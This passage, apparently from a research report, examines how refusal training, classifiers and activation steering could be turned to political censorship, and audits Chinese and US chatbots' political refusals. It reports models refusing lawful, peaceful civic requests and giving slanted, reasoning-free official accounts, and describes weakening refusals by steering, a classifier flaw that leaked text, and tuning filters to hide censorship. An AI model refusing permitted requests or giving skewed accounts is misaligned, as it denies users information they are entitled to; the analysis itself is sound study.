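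In preference training, the people and time needed to collect thousands of new rankings are probably a bigger obstacle than computing. Ouyang and colleagues used about 65 petaflop/s-days, a measure of total calculation, to train the largest InstructGPT on example answers and then optimise it. That was less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. These figures are from 2022 and may not hold for current models, but they show why a developer who wants a new target would not start from scratch.

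The classifier is the easiest of these to replace because the main model doesn't have to change. Replacing it therefore leaves the main model's other abilities intact, whereas preference training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tasks. An adjustment to the training method reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it. The four states could run one main model with a different classifier in each country, and each government could edit its own lists without asking the others to retrain anything.

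Training for an old target can interfere with a new one. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from several versions of the same model and got the best results from the base version. Versions that already had safety training did worse, probably because that training had taught them a different definition of harm. For example, a model might have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the new rule covered only chemical weapons. A developer with a copy of the base model can avoid this problem, but one who has only a safety-trained model may end up with a classifier that still applies some of the previous owner's rules.

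The classifier also depends heavily on the permitted list. When Sharma and colleagues left out the examples generated from it, the classifier's ability to catch attacks fell by more than 40% at the same limit on mistaken refusals. A censor would therefore have to describe both the forbidden subject and the acceptable speech near it. This is fairly simple for chemistry, where a textbook supplies most of the list, but for a massacre, officials would have to decide and write down which statements about the date, the square, the army and the student movement remain acceptable.

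Testing is the least reusable part. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its public contest, and the ten questions, the marking schemes and the successful attacks were all about weapons. A censor who wanted equal confidence in a political filter would have to repeat the testing with political questions, but could skip it if stopping most people most of the time was enough.

### An invented example of a filter

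Sharma and colleagues had to sharply reduce mistaken refusals before their classifiers were fit for use. An example with invented figures helps show how useful such a reduction is, and to whom.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 queries, and its operator wants to block 1% of them, or 10,000. The filter catches 95% of these, or 9,500, but it also wrongly blocks 5% of the other 990,000, or 49,500. About 84% of the 59,000 blocked queries are therefore ones the operator did not want to block. Wrongful blocks outnumber correct ones, even though the filter is 95% accurate on both groups, because there are 99 times as many ordinary queries as targeted ones.

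If engineers cut the rate of unintended blocks from 5% to 0.5% and the filter still catches 95% of the targeted queries, unintended blocks fall to 4,950 and their share of all blocks falls to about 34%.

For a team blocking requests about chemical weapons, this is an improvement. The filter wrongly refuses people such as students and nurses 44,550 fewer times. If employees spend a minute reviewing each block, their work falls from about 980 hours to about 240. The company is also less likely to lose customers over refusals and switch the filter off in response.

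An operator working for a censor saves the same 740 hours of review and keeps the same customers, and the censorship becomes less noticeable. If errors fall at random, a user who sends 20 ordinary queries a month has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block with the cruder filter and about a 10% chance with the better one. Most people using the cruder filter therefore soon find out that something is blocking their questions, and they have a reason to complain. With the better filter, a larger share of the blocks fall on people who asked about the forbidden subject, and they may be few, scattered and afraid to complain.

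The operator could also use the improvement to censor more. Lowering the score at which the filter blocks a query would catch some of the 500 targeted queries that now get through. The filter would also wrongly block more queries, but the number could stay far below the original 49,500.

Filter errors cluster around the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set, but 26.05% of those in a harder set. This clustering works against the censor, because a political filter's errors would presumably fall on historians, journalists and students of modern China, who know enough to recognise what is happening.

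The result also depends heavily on how rare the target is. If only 0.1% of queries were targeted, the better filter would make 950 intended blocks and 4,995 unintended ones, so 84% of its blocks would again be unintended. Requests for help with chemical weapons are presumably very rare, which is why Anthropic needed a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%. At that rate, the filter in the original example would make only 495 unintended blocks, about 5% of the total. Political questions may well be more common than requests for nerve gas, in which case a censor could manage with a less precise filter than a safety team needs. But Anthropic achieved its rate with a narrow, technical target, and a political filter might never come close.

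### Where a political target fits badly

Shifting political categories are a particular problem for the pipeline that uses synthetic examples. The model that writes the examples has no training data about an event that happened last week. Someone would have to supply the facts, including the ones the censor wants to suppress, before the model could write convincing questions about them. Until the new classifier was ready, the operator would probably fall back on a keyword list or an edited system prompt.

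Annotators disagree as well. OpenAI's contractors chose the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between two answers at random. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so the result often depended on one person's opinion. Ball and Hackemann point out that a government can reduce disagreement by hiring only people who share its views. The four-state project could not do that for a shared model. If it hired contractors from all four countries, the reward model would learn a mixture of their judgments that might satisfy none of the governments. Ouyang and colleagues think it impossible to align one system with everyone's preferences. They suggest models that developers can adapt to different groups, which in this project would mean a separate version for each government.

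Anthropic's success against jailbreaks is also weaker evidence than it seems that a censor would succeed. Its tests measured whether attackers could get detailed answers to a whole series of technical questions, because building a weapon takes many steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin the attempt. Disguising a request also tends to make the model less competent. One attack method cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%. That drop would matter a great deal to someone making a nerve agent, but hardly at all to someone asking whether the army fired on a crowd, because even a single clumsy sentence could answer that question.

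For the same reason, cutting off an answer midway protects a political secret less well than a weapons recipe. During the public contest, a fault in Anthropic's system let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is about a paragraph, which is too short to contain most of a weapons recipe but long enough to describe a massacre. To keep such a fact from a determined user, a censor would have to block the question or stop the answer within its first few words, and either would cause more wrongful blocks.

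Once a model's weights are published, other people can change what it refuses because, as Siddiqui and colleagues explain, training on examples and preferences mostly suppresses a behaviour without removing the ability behind it.

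## How does activation steering control refusal, and how precisely?

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so an operator can switch it on for one question and off for the next, without collecting rankings or training a new classifier. It is less clear whether it can make a model refuse one subject without making it refuse many others.

### How a refusal vector works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every fragment of the text as a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer performs a calculation on the list it receives, combines the result with that list and passes the new list on. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next fragment. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 40 layers, each list contains 5,120 numbers and is therefore a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

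To find a direction in this space that corresponds to refusal, researchers record the activations on refused and answered requests at one layer, usually at the last fragment of each request. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, give the usual calculation:

r = (average activation on refused requests) − (average activation on answered requests)

To induce a refusal, the operator adds this steering vector, r, to the activation h of a new request:

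h′ = h + λr

where λ sets the strength.

Suppose for simplicity that an activation had only two numbers. Refused requests average (3, 1) and answered ones average (1, 2), so r, the first average minus the second, is (2, −1). A harmless question about cooking might have the activation (1.2, 1.8). Adding r moves it to (3.2, 0.8), close to the average for refused requests. The later layers work from this new activation, so the model is likely to decline even though the user's words have not changed.

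The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common, such as being questions in English, but it can leave differences other than refusal. If all the refused requests concern weapons and all the answered ones concern cooking, the vector will partly represent weapons, so the choice of examples affects what the operator controls.

### Making a model refuse harmless requests

Cyberey and Evans refined the calculation to avoid labeling requests by hand. They scored each request from −1 (certain compliance) to 1 (certain refusal), based on stock phrases in the likely openings of the model's answer. Requests with clearer scores counted more in the averages. They calculated a vector at each layer from 1,000 requests and used another 500 to choose the layer whose readings best matched the model's refusals.

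They also changed how the vector is applied, moving each activation to a neutral point between refusal and compliance before adding the vector. They scaled the vector so that a strength of 1 corresponded to the strongest refusals the model produced by itself. With both changes, a given strength has roughly the same effect on every request.

Cyberey and Evans then tried the vector on 300 ordinary, harmless instructions, collecting five answers to each. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each answer was a refusal. Before steering, the estimate averaged between 0.01 and 0.03 in all eight models. At full strength, it rose to 1.00 in Google's Gemma-2B and 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.47 in Llama-2-7B. Five of the eight models reached at least 0.98. Refusals increased gradually with steering strength, so an operator could choose a setting in between.

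The vector came from contrasting a set of mostly harmful requests with harmless ones, yet it made models refuse harmless instructions. Cyberey and Evans describe their technique as "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship", and suggest that a company could steer towards refusal for children and towards compliance for business customers. An operator could presumably also vary the strength by country. Users who run a model themselves can also use steering to weaken its refusals.

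### Political refusals without the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans also found a difference between political and safety refusals in three reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, refused political prompts more often than harmful ones (43.6% against 25.7%). It left the reasoning section empty for 74.8% of the political prompts, 2.9% of the harmful prompts and 1.6% of the harmless ones.

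The contrast is even sharper among the refusals. About 95% of the political refusals came without any reasoning, compared with about 10% of the refusals of harmful prompts. When the model declined a harmful request, it usually reasoned first, and in one example it wrote that the request might violate its guidelines. This suggests that its developers trained the two kinds of refusal in different ways, or at least on different kinds of example. (DeepSeek built these models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so some of the behaviour may have come from Alibaba's training.)

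Another third of the political prompts got an answer with neither reasoning nor a stock refusal phrase. Cyberey and Evans report that these answers often followed the government's position. They call the skipped reasoning "thought suppression" and calculated a separate vector for it in the 7-billion-parameter version. Adding this vector made the model more likely to skip its reasoning. An operator could therefore control part of the process that leads to an answer, as well as whether the model answers. Cyberey and Evans did not test whether making the model skip its reasoning also makes its answers follow the government's position more often.

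### A blunt control

A model that refuses everything is useless to a censor. Calculating the vector from a narrower kind of refusal might solve this. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities.

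They compared the resulting vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, so the different kinds of refusal had different directions. But adding almost any of these vectors had nearly the same effect. With the hate-speech vector, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B refused all 100 harmful and all 100 benign test prompts. The vector with the weakest effect, from incomplete questions, made Llama-3-8B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the benign ones.

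The test was hard because Joad and colleagues chose benign prompts, half of which each model had already refused, and reported results at steering strengths close to saturation. Still, refusals of harmful and benign prompts also rose together at lower strengths. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share and that every vector activates.

The choice of vector mainly affected the wording. The vector from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the vectors from safety prompts produced references to harm or illegality. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma-2-9B. Two directions linked to different categories of refusal were about 75 degrees apart, and steering along one of them changed the vocabulary of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse. Neither study used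 political prompts, but control over wording could be useful to a censor, because a chatbot that seems not to understand a question about a massacre attracts less suspicion than one that cites a policy.

### Steering only on chosen topics

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made the control selective by adding a second vector. This condition vector represents a kind of request, such as hate speech, and decides when to apply the refusal vector:

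h′ = h + f · α · v

Here v is the refusal vector, α is its strength, and f is a switch. The software measures how closely the current request's activation matches the condition vector. If the match passes a threshold, f is 1 and the software steers the model towards refusal. Otherwise f is 0 and nothing changes. An operator can write rules such as "if input is about hate speech or adult content, then refuse".

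To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues had a model write 4,050 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless instruction. They extracted the main direction of difference between the two groups, then used software to find the layer and threshold that best separated them. The method doesn't change the steered model's weights. The search takes most of the time, but other researchers could repeat most of the experiments within an hour.

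The test used 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that had played no part in building the vectors.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had already trained for safety, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones.

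Lee and colleagues then built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health questions and crime planning. In one experiment, they made a Llama model that already refused hate speech and crime planning refuse legal and health questions too, while it kept answering ordinary requests. This is better evidence that steering could be misused politically than an experiment with bomb recipes would be, because it shows that an operator can make a model refuse lawful subjects that many people ask about for good reasons. Lee and colleagues had legitimate uses in mind, such as a health assistant that answers only health questions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside the chosen subject, and it did so even for subjects that the researchers had not used in building the vector, such as gambling and malware.

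For a censor, this selectivity removes the main drawback of steering, which is that a model that also refuses harmless questions, such as ones about cooking, would drive users away. A model that refuses only questions about a protest remains useful for everything else. The censor could add a condition for a new scandal in an afternoon, or adjust the threshold before a sensitive anniversary and restore it afterwards. In the four-state project, each government could attach its own conditions to the shared model. It would have to run the model itself or control the company that does, because steering requires access to the activations. Steering, like an output filter, is not stored in the weights, so anyone who runs a copy of them elsewhere would not be subject to it.

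The low rates of mistaken refusal may not carry over to political subjects. The harmless prompts in the main test were general instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, which are easy to tell from hate speech. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one subject worked better the more that subject differed from the others. For example, it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions. A censor often needs to make a fine distinction, such as between criticism of a party leader and a summary of his speech. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many requests for such summaries the model would wrongly refuse.

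Rules can also interfere with each other. When Lee and colleagues removed some of a model's existing refusals and added new ones at the same time, the new ones became less effective. When they restricted a model to a single subject, conditional steering worked better than a plain instruction in the prompt for most of the subjects they tested. This conflicts with the evidence Siddiqui and colleagues cite that prompts work better. Lee and colleagues tested small models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models may follow written instructions better.

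Sheng and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind depend on trial and error. Their alternative, AlphaSteer, learns a table of numbers, Δ, that calculates a different steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is almost zero for a large sample of benign prompts, which leaves the activations for those prompts nearly unchanged. For malicious prompts, Δh is close to the refusal vector r. The strength of the effect depends on the activation itself, so no separate switch is necessary. They report that AlphaSteer induced refusal of jailbreak attempts more reliably than earlier steering methods and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

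A censor could replace the malicious prompts with political questions without changing the calculation. The protected sample would then have to include ordinary questions about Chinese history and politics. If their activations resemble those of the forbidden questions, even the best Δ AlphaSteer can find won't leave the ordinary questions unaffected while pushing the forbidden ones strongly towards refusal.

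### Do political and safety refusals share machinery?

If a model used the same internal mechanism for safety and political refusals, strengthening the safety refusals would probably strengthen the political ones too. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, looked for this overlap in small open-weight models. He calculated a political direction from 24 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, and a safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the cosine between the two directions at three depths in each model.

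| Model (developer) | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi (01.AI) | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM (Zhipu) | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

In the Qwen, DeepSeek and Phi models, the two directions were nearly unrelated, with cosines of about 0.05 or less. This was also roughly true of Yi, although it hardly ever refused a political question. In GLM's early layers, the two directions were almost the same.

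The GLM result is fragile. When Frank calculated the political direction from a broader set of prompts, the cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. GLM also showed little political control for the overlap to explain, since it answered 88% of political questions in Chinese accurately. Of the other four models, only Qwen and DeepSeek slanted their political answers heavily, so the evidence for separate directions in models that censor comes mainly from those two.

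Frank's controls show how easily this kind of research can mislead. He trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell political prompts from others by their activations. It was right every time, but it was also right every time when he had it separate food from technology, and even when he shuffled the labels at random. With only 48 prompts and 4,096 numbers for each, some combination of those numbers would always fit the labels. Frank then trained the probe on five political subjects and tested it on a sixth. It was right 94–100% of the time at the best layer in each model, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. The models therefore represented political sensitivity as something more general than a list of events, which is the kind of signal a censor's condition vector would need.

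Small samples caused worse errors. Frank first estimated the safety direction from only eight pairs of prompts. When he used 120 pairs, the cosine fell from 0.83 to 0.06 for Yi and rose from −0.11 to 0.93 for GLM. He now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but his political direction still comes from only 24.

Nearly unrelated directions can still act through a shared mechanism later in the model. Frank reports that interfering with the safety direction in one Qwen model also removed its political censorship. His breakdown of 48 answers from that experiment is less clear, since it classes 35% of them as refusals and 23% as evasions. He treats a shared refusal mechanism as a hypothesis, which seems right. When he interfered with the political direction in the same model, the model confused events, writing about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. That direction evidently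 carried some of the model's knowledge of history. Interfering with unrelated directions, such as the one for formality, had little effect on political refusals in any of the models.

A much larger Qwen model, with 80 billion parameters, provides better evidence of separate control. *Refusal Steering* describes a vector that reduced political refusals while the model kept a safety score of 99% on a standard set of harmful requests. An operator could plausibly also increase political refusals alone, though the experiment did not test this.

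Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, later searched for the parts of a model that turn a sensitive subject into a refusal, concentrating on attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Using political prompts on a Qwen model with 1,152 heads, he identified one in the middle layers that seemed to trigger refusal and several later heads that strengthened it. He found the same arrangement, at different places, in Phi and Gemma, where he mainly used harmful requests. This suggests that both kinds of refusal work in a similar way, but it does not show that any one model uses the same heads for both.

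Control was spread over many components, not held by any one of these heads. In Phi, disabling the head that started the process left 32 of 33 answers as refusals, according to human judges. This spread of control may be why adding a vector to the whole activation works better than adjusting a single part.

The follow-up also shows how narrow political refusal can be. Qwen refused only 9 of 120 prompts across 15 political subjects, including all 8 on Tiananmen. A vector calculated from such a model's refusals would mostly represent one event. This fits Frank's earlier study, in which a direction calculated from Tiananmen prompts strongly affected Tiananmen refusals, while one calculated from eight subjects only weakly affected refusals overall. A censor would probably have to build a separate vector for each subject.

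### Is one direction enough?

Everything so far assumes that a single vector can control refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested this assumption for two kinds of refusal. They asked how many directions are needed to control each kind reliably. Control is reliable if adding the directions induces refusal, removing them suppresses it, and the model's answers stay coherent. If two directions worked much better than one, and three worked no better than two, the number needed would be two.

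For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough. Using up to five brought little further improvement in either of the small models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen, removing three or five directions lowered the score because the answers became less coherent. Several different directions worked about equally well, which agrees with Joad and colleagues' findings.

The other kind was refusal on instruction, in which Wang and colleagues told a model to decline everything, even a request to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Five directions were not enough to control these refusals reliably. Llama still refused after the directions were removed. Removing them from Qwen altered the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals were also of little use.

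Steering failed most clearly when the researchers tried to suppress refusals, whereas a censor mostly wants to induce them. Cyberey and Evans had already made models refuse nearly all harmless requests with one vector. The new result may even help a censor slightly, if a ban that an operator writes into the system prompt is harder to steer away than one that developers train into the weights. That is a guess based on two small models and 50 prompts per test. Wang and colleagues did not test political refusals, which could resemble either kind. Developers may train them into a model the same way as safety refusals, but the requests are often as harmless as a question about nuclear fusion.

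### When the model stops refusing

A refusal vector doesn't help an operator who wants the model to give an approved account instead of refusing. Frank's first study suggests that this form of control is already common. He gave several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, refused one. Qwen3, from April 2025, refused four. The two Qwen3.5 models he tested, from February 2026, refused none.

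Google's Gemini model rated how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). The average score rose from 4.33 in Qwen2.5 to 4.83 in Qwen3 and 5.00 in Qwen3.5. The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, so they did not slant all history. The newest models refused least often, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that they were the freest.

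The evidence is weak for what Frank describes as a shift from refusal to narrative steering. Refusals rose before they fell, the whole change amounts to four prompts, and the models differ in size. Qwen2.5 already scored 4.33 while refusing almost nothing, so narrative steering was well established before refusals disappeared.

The ratings are also uncertain. In a separate check of 96 answers, Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, but a human judge agreed on only 14. The judge found most of the rest incomplete, vague or accurate. Gemini's scores for Qwen may therefore be too high, and the rise from 4.83 to 5.00 could easily be noise.

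The evidence that Qwen models give approved accounts is stronger than the evidence for the trend. Human reviewers classed 94% of Qwen2.5's answers to 32 Chinese-language questions as propaganda, and a second reviewer largely agreed on that category. Liu and colleagues also found that counting only open refusals understates political control, since deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English.

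These results do not show that anyone used activation steering to produce the slanted answers, since training on approved texts would be enough. To get the same effect by steering, an operator would need a vector calculated from approved and unapproved accounts of the same events, and the researchers in these studies did not try to build one.

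## What do tests of released models show about political refusal?

Researchers can test a released model for political refusal by sending it requests and classifying the answers, without knowing which method its developer used. Choosing the requests is the hard part, because a model that refuses to help with a protest in China might refuse requests about protests anywhere, or about politics in general. In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing only where a request was set.

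### The same request in three places

Each request in the main experiment came from a self-described ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. The 216 political requests covered 18 subjects, such as the minimum wage, pension reform and voter identification, and each request had three versions. One version named two Chinese cities, another two cities in a foreign democracy, and the third two invented towns. Only the place names and the word for the government differed between versions.

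Liu and colleagues sent the requests in English to four models from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The table gives the share of requests that each group explicitly refused.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
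|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Naming Chinese cities at least tripled the Chinese models' refusal rate, which was roughly a quarter for requests set elsewhere. General caution about politics probably explains some of the refusals, but caution alone would lead a model to refuse all three versions about equally often. The invented towns make it unlikely that any place name would have had the same effect. Kimi supplied a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

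The experiment's requests came from templates, so they are less varied than 216 questions from real users would be. Two AI models classified the answers. Their classifications nearly always matched each other, and closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480 answers, but a full human check is still under way. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a company's own content filter as refusals, so their figures don't show whether a restriction was in the model's weights or in the software around it.

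### Organising people and criticising the government

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left up a good deal of criticism of the government, even when it was harsh, but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots follow the same pattern. Half of their requests were for help organising other people, for example for a strike, a boycott or a public meeting. The other half were for help with research or writing that the user would do alone. In each half, some requests came from users who supported the government's policy and others from users who opposed it.

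The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organise people and 32.6% of the solitary ones. They were stricter about organising whichever side the user took:

| | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

A user who wanted to organise a peaceful event supporting the government was therefore more likely to be refused than a user who wanted to criticise it on their own. This is hard to explain if the models only screen out hostile opinions. Organising in itself does not explain much of the difference either. In a small control set about activities such as a charity book drive for a library, requests to organise people raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, compared with 27 for the political requests.

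But the models also refused about 42% of the solitary, critical requests, which the social-media research suggests a Chinese censor would often tolerate. That figure is an average across all three settings. Most refusals concerned China, so the rate for criticism of Chinese policies was probably much higher.

These refusals do not seem to come from confusion. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to label the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four labelled every item, and they recognised that solitary criticism involved no mobilisation 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to label 62 of 432 items, all of them about organising people in China. The comparison is not exact, because the labelling test was in Chinese and the 42% figure comes from English requests. But a model that can make the distinction in one language can probably make it in the other.

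### Are Chinese models stricter about politics overall?

A comparison of Chinese and US models gave a much weaker result. Liu and colleagues matched 58 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as rigging an election or staging a military coup, with nonpolitical harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between the two countries' models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests, but with only eight models, such a difference could easily be due to chance.

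The difference between the four Chinese and four US models was not statistically significant. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and if country of origin made no difference, the real division should look like any other. About 17 of the 70 divisions produced a difference at least as large as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.243, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

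This test would be poor evidence of censorship even with more models, because a chatbot should refuse to plan a coup whether or not it was built to censor. The p-value also doesn't apply to the place-name experiment, which compared each model's answers with its own answers to other versions of the same request.

In that experiment, nearly all the refusals by US models also concerned China, and these models refused almost none of the solitary requests. Liu and colleagues' regression implies that the US models refused about 22% of requests to organise people against the government and about 8% of requests to organise people in its favour. One possible explanation is concern for the user's safety, because someone who organises an opposition strike in Shenzhen risks arrest. The experiment did not test this, and the same concern could explain some of the Chinese models' refusals.

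The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which major US models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised the leaders of democracies. The description is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the same pattern.

### Questions about people and events

The gap between countries is easier to see when people ask chatbots for facts. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China.

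When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five US models refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Inaccuracy separates the two groups less clearly than refusal does. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the US models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the US range.

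Seven of the nine models in the study are dated 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are dated 2025. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, so the set includes no later scandals. The 60% figure for BaiChuan is good evidence about an early Chinese chatbot but little evidence about one released this year.

Noels and colleagues tested models from Western countries, China and Russia. They asked each one to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and collected 156,486 answers. Only 3.3% were refusals. Models from every region sometimes refused or left out information, mostly in ways that seemed to suit the provider's domestic audience. A provider's model typically did only one of the two.

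National origin is also a rough category, because models from the same country can differ. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured how favourably 19 models described political figures. Besides differences between regions, they found that US models differed from one another over progressive values, and that Chinese models aimed at users abroad differed from those aimed at users at home.

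### Why the audits of DeepSeek disagree

Published estimates of how much DeepSeek's R1 model censors range from about 2% to nearly 100%, mostly because they use different questions and definitions of censorship.

*R1dacted* gathered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. It removed any that one of three US models flagged as unsafe, then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored. That selection makes R1's censorship rate 100%, the highest figure reported, so the set is useful for studying how R1 censors but not how often. In 97.3% of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It openly refused in the other 2.7%.

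The researchers also wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive subjects, without selecting them by R1's answers. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. It was most open about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign, but still censored two-thirds of those questions. These figures are a better estimate of how R1 handles sensitive questions in English.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* reports far less refusal. The study asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. DeepSeek's service blocked or left blank 12 answers (1.9%). For another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's written reasoning mentioned the topic but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

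The two audits measure censorship differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. *R1dacted* counts a stock answer declaring that Taiwan has always belonged to China as censorship, but the same answer would pass the keyword test in *Information Suppression* because it mentions Taiwan. The keyword test can also wrongly fail an answer that discusses a topic in different words.

*Information Suppression* also compares R1's answers with answers that another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote from R1's reasoning. R1's answers contained fewer references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation than V3's. But V3's answers are an imperfect guide to what one would expect from that reasoning. In *R1dacted*, V3 censored about 13% of the questions that R1 had censored, so the comparison may miss whatever both models leave out.

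Results for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output conflict more sharply. Cyberey and Evans found that the largest one they tested refused 43.6% of political prompts. *R1dacted* found that none of six such models, including that one, censored more than 0.3% of its 10,030 questions. The way *R1dacted* filtered its questions may explain part of the difference. It found that an OpenAI model also censored about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection about the Chinese Communist Party, because many asked for something harmful. If Cyberey and Evans used similar prompts, some of the refusals they counted as political were probably ordinary safety refusals.

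QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, mostly about Tiananmen. This suggests that a Chinese company can release a capable model with little political refusal in its weights. But the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed, so almost any other model would do better on them, and the result isn't a fair ranking of Alibaba and DeepSeek. The figure also counts only clear refusals, and Frank found that later Alibaba models rarely refused political questions but gave answers close to the party line.

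The same QwQ model was much stricter on its official website. Alibaba, or whoever ran the site for it, had apparently put most of the restrictions in the surrounding software. Someone who tested only the downloaded model would have missed them, and without that model for comparison, a tester using the website might have attributed them to the weights.

### Regulation, caution or training data?

Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content in public AI services, so regulation is an obvious explanation for the refusals. Pan and Xu tested it indirectly with 30 less sensitive questions that people in China can discuss openly. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much narrower on these questions. It should have been about as wide if Chinese models refused more because they were less capable or because Chinese customers wanted something different. ChatGLM, the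 Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one released before the rules took effect in August 2023. This suggests that regulation mattered, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its openness just as well.

QwQ fits this explanation too. A company that wants to satisfy a regulator of public services has more reason to restrict its website than the model files people download. DeepSeek evidently restricted its own model files anyway, so the law alone does not determine where a company puts its controls.

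Over-cautious safety training is a rival explanation. A model that has learned to refuse requests about violence or extremism may also refuse a request about a sit-in because it looks similar. This could explain why Chinese models refused a quarter of requests even when the setting was a foreign democracy. It is a poor explanation for the jump in refusals when the cities were Chinese, unless the safety training contained examples about China.

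A few censored training examples might be enough to make a model censor its answers. A further experiment in *R1dacted* trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored its replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores hardly fell. When a single fixed refusal replaced R1's stock answers, ten examples were enough for a 98.5% rate. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects that the added examples had not covered.

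This experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a developer who wants political refusals can train them into a model with very little effort. It also suggests that a developer could add them by accident, by training on another company's output without noticing a few dozen censored answers in it.

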